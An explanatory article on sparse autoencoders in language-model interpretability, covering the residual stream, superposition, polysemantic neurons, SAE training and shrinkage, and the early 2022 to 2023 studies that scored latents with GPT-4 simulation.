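# Sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of large language models: expansion, sparsity and the search for human-interpretable concepts

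## Background: why a language model's internal numbers are hard to read

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger network in a form people may find easier to read. Researchers mostly use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As it processes text, such a model computes long lists of numbers. The autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, which it learns from examples. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a dog. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a network does from its internal computations.

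Anyone with a copy of a language model can print out its internal numbers. They are hard to read because of how the model combines them and, if a widely held hypothesis is right, because they carry more separate pieces of information than there are numbers.

### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. Attention is how the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" a few positions earlier. An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer.

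Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After layer L it is simply a sum:

stream after layer L = token's initial vector + all attention outputs up to layer L + all MLP outputs up to layer L

Layers pass information to each other only through this sum. If an early layer detects that the text is French, later layers can use that fact only because the early layer added a vector to the stream. That vector stays there until another layer adds its negative.

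Inside the MLP block the arithmetic is different. Writing x for the stream, the block computes

update = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is a function that acts on each number separately. In the original transformer σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that come out of σ are the outputs of the block's neurons. A neuron is therefore a unit inside an MLP block, and it is not the same thing as a coordinate of the residual stream.

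A model also has many more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. They expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

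### Why one coordinate need not mean anything

Suppose someone rotates a trained model's residual stream, so that every vector x becomes Rx for some rotation matrix R, and adjusts the rest of the model to compensate. Each matrix that takes input from the stream gets the reverse rotation (W₁ becomes W₁R⁻¹), and everything that adds to the stream gets the rotation itself (W₂ becomes RW₂). The neurons now receive W₁R⁻¹Rx, which equals W₁x, as before. The model's output is unchanged, but every coordinate of the stream holds a different number. If coordinate 17 tracked French before the rotation, it now holds a blend of all the old coordinates. Researchers therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no operation favours one set of axes over another.

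The same rotation argument fails for neurons, because the order of the rotation and the ReLU matters. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1. Applying the ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron axes are therefore special, and a concept has at least some reason to line up with one of them.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation argument on a real model. They replaced a normalisation step that depends slightly on the choice of axes, then applied a random rotation to the trained model. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

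In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. In a typical layer of one 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the model's directions were arbitrary. The researchers who trained it provisionally attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each stored weight separately. New models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed essentially as well as the original. The extreme coordinates therefore look like a by-product of training, and they give little reason to expect the other coordinates to be individually meaningful.

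### Neurons with several meanings

That leaves neurons as the natural thing to study. Some are quite readable, but many are not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron responds to each of these separately rather than to some subtle property they share.

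A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a single-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Such neurons are not rare. Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

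Neurons with several meanings also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, as Olah and colleagues point out, and researchers can't examine these one at a time.

### Features as directions

Directions might be the right unit if coordinates and neurons are not. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates. If the whole space is rotated, a direction rotates with it and still picks out the same information, whereas a single coordinate does not. The best-known early evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that each represent one word. The vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction encoded gender.

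The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that an activation x is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction for one feature, a property of the input that the model represents, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token. The features can be complicated functions of the text, but the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear. Training would plausibly produce such a representation because a neuron in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, while other representations would take several layers to decode.

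Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which linear features are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's output in the expected way. Some concepts, however, take up several dimensions at once or lie along curves, which is evidence against the strong version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

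Researchers also have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property humans understand", excludes whatever a model might discover before we do. They tentatively settled on the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

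### More features than dimensions

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. A model of human language could presumably use far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

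Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would ever pay this price. Their toy network squeezes a list of feature strengths f into a shorter vector h = Wf, whose directions are the columns of W, and then tries to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They generated the features artificially. Each is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and some features count for more in the loss than others. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero:

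- When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
- When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

The pentagon example can be checked by hand. The five directions are numbered in order around the circle, each of length 1 and 72° from the next. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two steps apart. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction estimates how active that feature is. The right-hand column shows each result after subtracting 0.31 and setting negative numbers to zero, as a ReLU with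 a negative offset does.

| Features active at strength 1 | Dot products with directions 1 to 5 | After the offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| all five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference, and the only error is that the feature comes out too weak. Two neighbouring features are also recovered when active together, because their overlap strengthens both readings. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the readout misses both and gives feature 2, which is absent. No other readout could fix this, because the activation is the same as for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. When all five features are active, they cancel, leaving the same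 activation as when none are.

Whether it is worth storing more features than there are dimensions therefore depends on how often features are active together. If five features are each active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on about 8% of inputs. At 1% this falls to about one input in a thousand, and at 50% it rises to 81%. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off for two on-or-off features, each active with probability p, that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Dropping one feature gives an average error of p. Keeping both gives 2p², because errors arise only when both are active. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.1 if one is dropped and 0.02 if both are kept. Achieving the lower error requires a nonlinear readout, however, since the best linear one recovers only half the variance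 of each feature, no matter how rare they are.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its neurons, even if the readout has to be linear. The number of features active at once is still the main constraint. According to results collected by Shi and colleagues, the width a layer needs grows nearly with the square of that number if a single linear readout must work on every combination of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each activation need a width only roughly proportional to the number of active features.

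### Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis

These results show that superposition can happen and that training produces it in a toy network, but not that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

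Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. If a model stores two features across two neurons, in directions at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons will respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that training can preserve this assignment even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

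Bricken and colleagues describe a third way neurons can become polysemantic, which comes from how language models learn. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. This was a large part of why Bricken and colleagues gave up trying to build models whose neurons would be monosemantic from the start.

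Dictionary methods can find readable directions even in models without superposition, so finding them does not prove that a model has superposition. In 2026, some researchers also argued that individual neurons are readable after all.

Researchers can read the toy network's feature directions from the matrix W, but they don't know how many directions a language model has or where they point. Even with a firm proof of superposition, they would still have to estimate the directions from the activations.

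## December 2022: how a sparse autoencoder expands and reconstructs an activation

Estimating unknown directions from data is an old problem, and vision scientists had a method for it long before language models existed. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They treated each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns:

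image = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Olshausen and Field had to find both the weights aᵢ and the patterns φᵢ. They looked for patterns whose weighted sum matched each image with low squared error, while putting most of the weight on a few patterns. Researchers call this method sparse coding and the set of patterns a dictionary.

For each image, the algorithm held the patterns fixed and adjusted the weights until the cost function stopped decreasing. It then changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many images, and repeated both steps. On artificial images built from known patterns, it recovered those patterns, including ones that were not at right angles to each other. On 16×16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs, it turned 192 random patterns into mostly short, oriented edges, much like the ones that cortical cells respond to, even though the cost function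 did not specify edges.

With an activation in place of the image, the formula becomes the linear representation hypothesis. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published an interim research report called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They proposed learning a dictionary of a language model's features in a similar way, but with a very simple neural network instead of the alternating algorithm.

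### Encoder, decoder and loss

The network has an encoder, which turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an activation. The version that Bricken and colleagues used a year later is, with the letters simplified,

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The list f has m numbers, one for each latent, and fᵢ is the strength of latent i on this token. E is the encoder matrix, with m rows and n columns, and row i holds the weights that latent i uses to detect its pattern. The m numbers in b set how strong a match each latent needs before it activates. D is the decoder matrix, whose columns d₁, d₂, … are the decoder directions. The vector c is roughly a typical activation, which the network subtracts at the start and adds back at the end (the 2022 version omitted it). The decoder computes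 the reconstruction x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, so the latents are candidate features and their decoder directions are candidate feature directions.

The expansion factor is m/n. A larger factor makes the method take more compute, because both matrices have m × n entries. For an activation of 10,000 numbers and an expansion factor of 100, Bricken and colleagues estimated that the autoencoder would have about 20 billion parameters.

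Expansion alone achieves nothing. With two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, the network could copy every activation perfectly and leave it as unreadable as before. The loss rules this out by charging for the latents in use:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty. ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of f, which equals the sum of the strengths because the ReLU never outputs a negative number. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger λ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction.

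The L1 penalty pushes every active latent towards zero with the same constant force, and latents that do little for the reconstruction reach zero. It would be more natural to penalize the number of active latents, but that number stays the same when a latent's strength changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't use it.

The penalty only works if the columns of the decoder matrix D have a fixed length. Otherwise the network could halve every strength in f and double every column of D, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero without switching off any latents. Researchers therefore hold each column at length 1.

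### One training step

To get training data, researchers run the language model on ordinary text, save its activations at one layer and shuffle them. Each training step computes f, x̂ and the loss for a batch of saved activations (256 in the 2022 report), then adjusts E, D and the offsets, but not the language model, to reduce the loss.

An example with one latent in two dimensions shows what the adjustment does. The activation is x = (2, 0), the latent's decoder direction is d = (0.8, 0.6), its strength is 1.5, λ is 0.2 and the offsets are zero. The reconstruction is (1.2, 0.9), so the error vector x − x̂ is (0.8, −0.9) and the loss is 1.45 + 0.30 = 1.75.

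- The slope of the loss with respect to the strength is λ − 2d·(x − x̂). A strength grows if the error vector still points along the latent's direction by more than λ/2, and otherwise it shrinks. Here the slope is 0.2 − 2(0.1) = 0, so 1.5 is already the best strength for this direction and the encoder stays as it is.
- The slope with respect to the decoder direction is −2f(x − x̂), or (−2.4, 2.7). Part of this would only change the length of d. Removing that part leaves (−2.16, 2.88).
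- A step of 0.05 against this slope moves d to (0.908, 0.456), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.894, 0.449).

The angle between the direction and the activation has fallen from 37° to 27°, and the loss has fallen to 1.19. Over millions of activations, each column of D turns towards whatever its latent repeatedly fails to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues at first only reset the columns to length 1 after each step. They got a slightly lower loss by also removing the part of the slope that lies along each column before the step, because otherwise the Adam training algorithm keeps a record of changes that the reset then undoes.

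If a latent has strength zero on an activation, training on that activation does not adjust it, because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. A latent that has strength zero on every activation is called dead.

### Why use an encoder at all

Even when the dictionary is known, finding the sparsest code for an activation requires choosing which few latents to combine. With 512 latents, there are about 290 billion ways to choose five. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Replacing the count of active latents with the L1 penalty gives a much easier problem, which statisticians call the Lasso, but standard methods still need many rounds of adjustment for each activation. An encoder replaces these rounds with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) accordingly defines a sparse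 autoencoder as "amortized sparse inference", meaning that the encoder is trained once and can then quickly compute a code for every later activation.

Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing an encoder after trying several classical methods. An encoder is faster, and they worried that the classical methods were too strong, because a long search might extract information from an activation that the language model itself cannot access. An encoder is built much like an MLP block, so it should be able to recover about as much as the model can.

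However, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with a single linear layer cannot recover every sparse code that a slower method can, if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. On small artificial datasets with 16 features in 8 dimensions, classical sparse coding matched the true feature strengths over 10% better than the autoencoder did.

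They also questioned the worry about stronger encoders. On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model, they compared the standard encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer. GPT-4o wrote a description of each latent, and a second copy used the description to try to predict which texts would activate the latent. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 for the encoder with the extra layer and about 0.6 for the standard one, so a stronger encoder need not make latents harder to describe. This does not fully address Bricken and colleagues' concern, because a latent can be easy to describe without being something the language model uses.

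### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, use directions of length 1 that are 120° apart:

d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (0.87, −0.5), d₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

The dot product of any two of the three vectors is −0.5. The three add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both give the activation (0.87, 0.5), as do infinitely many others. All of them have the same reconstruction error, but their L1 penalties differ. The strengths add up to 2 in (1, 1, 0) and 5 in (2, 2, 1), and (1, 1, 0) has the lowest penalty of all these codes.

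This depends on strengths never being negative and on the true code being sparse. If strengths could be negative, (0, 0, −1) would give the same activation with a total of only 1. If the language model had all three features active at (2, 2, 1), the sparsest answer would be wrong, and the activation alone would not be enough to detect the error.

An encoder has to find the code in one pass. The simplest choice is to use the decoder directions for detection as well, so that row i of E is dᵢ. Researchers call this tying the weights. With tied weights and no offsets or penalty, the encoder gives:

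| True code | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0) | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | (0.3, 0, 0) |

The autoencoder recovers a single feature perfectly. It recovers two equally strong features at half strength, because each feature's direction points partly away from the other's. If one feature is half as strong as the other, the autoencoder doesn't recover the weaker one at all.

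Better encoder weights would fix some of these cases but not all of them. The encoder row w for latent 1 reads feature 1 correctly at every strength of feature 2 only if w·d₁ = 1 and w·d₂ = 0. Reading feature 1 correctly alongside feature 3 also requires w·d₃ = 0. No w can meet all three conditions, because the three directions add up to zero, so their dot products with w must too, but the required values add up to 1. An offset doesn't help, since it shifts every reading by the same amount. This is a small example of O'Neill and colleagues' theorem.

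Letting the encoder weights differ from the decoder weights still helps in practice. Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents had similar decoder directions, training moved their encoder rows further apart, which made the latents easier to distinguish. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction.

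### Shrinkage

Even a perfect encoder would get the strengths wrong, because the loss rewards it for doing so. Take a feature of strength 2 that is active alone, with λ = 0.2. If the latent has exactly the right direction and strength f, the loss is

(2 − f)² + 0.2f

At f = 2 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.40. The minimum is at f = 1.9, where the loss is 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39. In general, the loss is lowest when f is λ/2 below the feature's true strength, and a feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero. Researchers call this shrinkage.

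The shrinkage is larger when directions overlap. In the three-direction example with the same λ, the code with the lowest loss for (1, 1, 0) is (0.8, 0.8, 0), so each active latent shrinks by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) looked for shrinkage in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on each layer's 512-dimensional activations. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the originals. They then froze the encoder, so that the same latents stayed active, and retrained the decoder with an adjustable scale for each latent and no penalty. The retraining reduced the squared error by 9%. The language model predicts text less well when reconstructions replace its real activations, and the retraining removed 24% of that decline.

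The simple formula implies that the loss of strength should not depend on how often a feature occurs, but Wright and Sharkey found that the retrained scales were strongly related to frequency. They suspected that interference between latents also lowers the learned strengths. That would be a fault of the encoder, which retraining the decoder cannot repair. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) instead dealt with shrinkage by separating the choice of latents from the estimate of their strengths.

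### Why a latent should stand for one concept

The reason to expect readable latents is that training favors descriptions that use few latents at low strength. If the language model builds each activation from a few concepts, a dictionary with one latent per concept can describe each activation with a few latents. A dictionary whose latents mix concepts needs more of them, or needs them at greater strength. Training should therefore produce latents that match the concepts.

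For example, if two features A and B have directions at right angles and occur separately, each at strength 1, a dictionary with one latent for each feature gives an L1 total of 1 on every token. If the latents all pointed at 45° to the two features, every token would need two of them at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41, so the dictionary with one latent per feature has a lower L1 penalty.

The opposite is true if A and B always occur together. Separate latents then have activations that total 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them gives 1.41 with the same reconstruction. Training should therefore merge A and B into one latent, however different they seem to a person. If B never occurs without A, the pair of latents with the lowest total is one for A alone and one for A and B together, so the latent for A is inactive whenever B is present. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption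 in SAEs* (2024) confirms in small artificial models that co-occurrence has this effect.

A dictionary with too few latents has to leave out rare concepts or combine them with others. Extra latents can also cause problems, because a latent for "A and B" lowers the sparsity penalty on every token where both concepts occur, even if they occur together only by chance.

So the argument assumes that concepts are linear directions, that they are sparse, that they appear separately often enough, and that the autoencoder has a suitable number of latents. *Explaining Taking features out of superposition* (2023), a plain-language guide to the Conjecture report, calls the first two assumptions "conjectures". Even if they hold, training may not find the right dictionary. When the dictionary is known, minimising the L1 norm provably recovers sparse codes under certain conditions, one of which is that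 the directions don't overlap too much. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the large dictionaries used on language models necessarily violate this condition. An autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary itself, and *Research Report Alternative sparsity methods* (2024) says its author knew of no proof that the L1 penalty is a sound way to do that.

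In 2025, researchers proved some guarantees for narrower cases. Cui and colleagues proved that a simplified autoencoder, with tied weights and no penalty, recovers the true features and no others when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a different training algorithm recovers the true features, assuming the data follow a particular statistical model.

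The least secure step is the last one, from the directions that generated the data to human concepts. The proofs concern only those directions, and the loss doesn't refer to human concepts at all. A sparse code for text could be full of punctuation habits and fragments of common phrases. Olshausen and Field's result is encouraging because their sparse code found edges, which brains also use, but few people would describe a photograph by listing its edges. Sharkey himself wrote in a later review of the Conjecture report that autoencoders probably don't learn the features that matter most to the network's computation, and that the features they do learn are probably too fine-grained.

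### The test on artificial data

Since nobody knows a language model's true feature directions, the Conjecture team began with artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about five of them, at random strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were much more common than others. The team also tried to correlate the features, but only by setting how likely each one was to occur. Given those probabilities, they drew each feature independently, so the data barely covered concepts that tend to appear together.

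They scored each dictionary by its mean max cosine similarity. For each true direction, they took the cosine of the angle between it and the closest decoder direction, and then they averaged these cosines over all 512 true directions. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one of this size would score about 0.2. Surplus or duplicate latents don't lower the score.

The autoencoder was given only the finished activations, yet it recovered almost all the directions. The team wrote that the result came "to our slight surprise", since they had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too small, so low reconstruction error does not prove that the dictionary is correct. Recovery worked for penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3, and with up to eight times as many latents as features. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding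 in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced these results with its own code.

Larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, partly because the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each latent.

### Real activations looked different

The team then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They used the 1,024 neuron outputs of an MLP block instead of the residual stream. Without true directions to compare against, they relied on signs that had accompanied success in the artificial data:

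- Dead latents had begun to appear once the dictionary was larger than the number of features. In the language model there were none, even with 102,400 latents.
- There had been a range of penalties over which both parts of the loss barely changed. The language model showed no clear equivalent.
- Dictionaries of different sizes had contained similar directions. In the language model their mean max cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of 66°.

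The last of these signs was doubtful even in the artificial data. *Explaining Taking features out of superposition* points out that the highest agreement there seems to have come from a dictionary with half as many latents as features. A dictionary that has learned only the most common features will agree well with a larger one that has learned them all.

Taken at face value, the absence of dead latents meant that this small model had more than 100,000 features. The team gave that figure with heavy caveats, and Sharkey later regretted publishing it because readers took it too seriously. The team's possible explanations included noise and the possibility that each real feature spans a range of directions instead of having just one. Sharkey came to suspect that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The team had collected about 15 million activations, while Bricken and colleagues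 later used 8 billion.

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge found support for this suspicion in a follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*. They shrank the language model's residual stream to 16 dimensions and its MLP blocks to 64 neurons, and made the artificial data harder by using eight features per dimension instead of two. The results from the language model and the artificial data now looked much more alike, and the team very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features.

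They also looked at what a random sample of 31 latents responded to. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters and another to decimal points in inequalities. They marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, and some others look mixed too, such as one that responded to the word "parking" and the token "Im".

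## 2023: the first dictionaries learned from language models

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge examined their 31 latents themselves, which isn't practical for a dictionary with thousands. The two studies that did most to establish sparse autoencoders in 2023 used language models for much of this work, following a method OpenAI had developed for neurons.

### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Their method has three steps:

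1. GPT-4 receives a few excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, with its activity on each token rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It writes a short label.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 receives the label and some new excerpts, but not the neuron's activity on them, and predicts that activity token by token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. A perfect label gets 1, and a useless one gets about 0.

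Suppose a neuron activates at 8 and 6 on two of eight tokens and at zero on the rest. If the label leads GPT-4 to predict 10 on both tokens, the score is 0.99, because correlation ignores the overall scale. If the label covers only the first token, so that GPT-4 predicts zero on the second, the score falls to 0.77.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. This test is easier because GPT-4 mainly has to distinguish strong activity from none.

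Even so, just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had labels that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the labels by showing the excerpts to GPT-4 in four simpler ways, but the labels for randomly chosen neurons still scored about 0.12 on average.

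Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to match GPT-4's predictions more closely, and repeated. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, this raised the average top-and-random score in one layer from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718. However, the search optimised the score, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 uses these directions. A sparse autoencoder is trained without the labels or scores, so a high score for its latents is more informative.

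A label can score highly and still be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the test sentences that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated a neuron fitted its label. They also swapped a neuron's value between prompts to see whether the model's answer changed as the label implied, and found no evidence that it did.

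Their example is a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. If none of them mentions 2001, the label can get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, therefore describes simulation scoring as biased towards recall, meaning that it favours labels that cover everything a unit responds to, even if they also cover things it doesn't. Researchers later developed tests that need less compute and check whether labels are too broad as well as too narrow.

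### Dictionaries for the residual stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart, Sharkey and colleagues (2023) applied simulation scoring to latents. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Their autoencoder had the same form as Bricken and colleagues', except that its weights were tied and it omitted the typical activation c. They trained on 5 to 50 million activations, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

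GPT-4 wrote a label for each latent from five excerpts, and GPT-3.5 used the label to predict the latent's activity. The test used five excerpts with high activity and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The paper lists the results for the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary. The latents are in arbitrary order, so these five were not chosen for their results.

| GPT-4's label, shortened | Score |
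|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is 0.31. The second label would fit almost any verb, and predictions based on it were slightly worse than uninformed guesses. The highest-scoring label covers two unrelated things, so a latent can score comparatively well without being monosemantic.

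These scores are low in absolute terms, and the paper's claim is about how they compare with other ways of choosing directions. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from each of five sources on Pythia-70M:

- latents from dictionaries with an expansion factor of 2
- the raw coordinates of the residual stream
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most
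- independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a bell curve. A direction that is usually near zero and occasionally large fits this description.

In the early layers, latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. Raw coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument. The latents' advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, the second to last, latents scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives.

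Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the scoring method might partly explain the weaker results in later layers. Latents there may respond to more complicated properties, or be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't given. GPT-4 also sometimes misses patterns that depend on the previous or next token. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that sparse autoencoders work less well in later layers.

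They also checked whether the comparison put PCA and ICA at a disadvantage. A latent is active only above a threshold, while a PCA or ICA direction is positive on a large share of tokens, which could make the direction harder to label. Limiting PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as the autoencoder had closed only a small part of the gap. When they scored on random excerpts alone, all the scores dropped, but the latents still scored higher, especially in the early layers.

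The 2023 comparison probably overstated the autoencoder's lead over ICA. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, point out that the ICA baseline used a standard implementation that often fails to converge on language-model activations. With a more stable version, they found ICA competitive with public sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts from a few directions. ICA still can't replace a very large dictionary, because it can't return more directions than the stream has dimensions.

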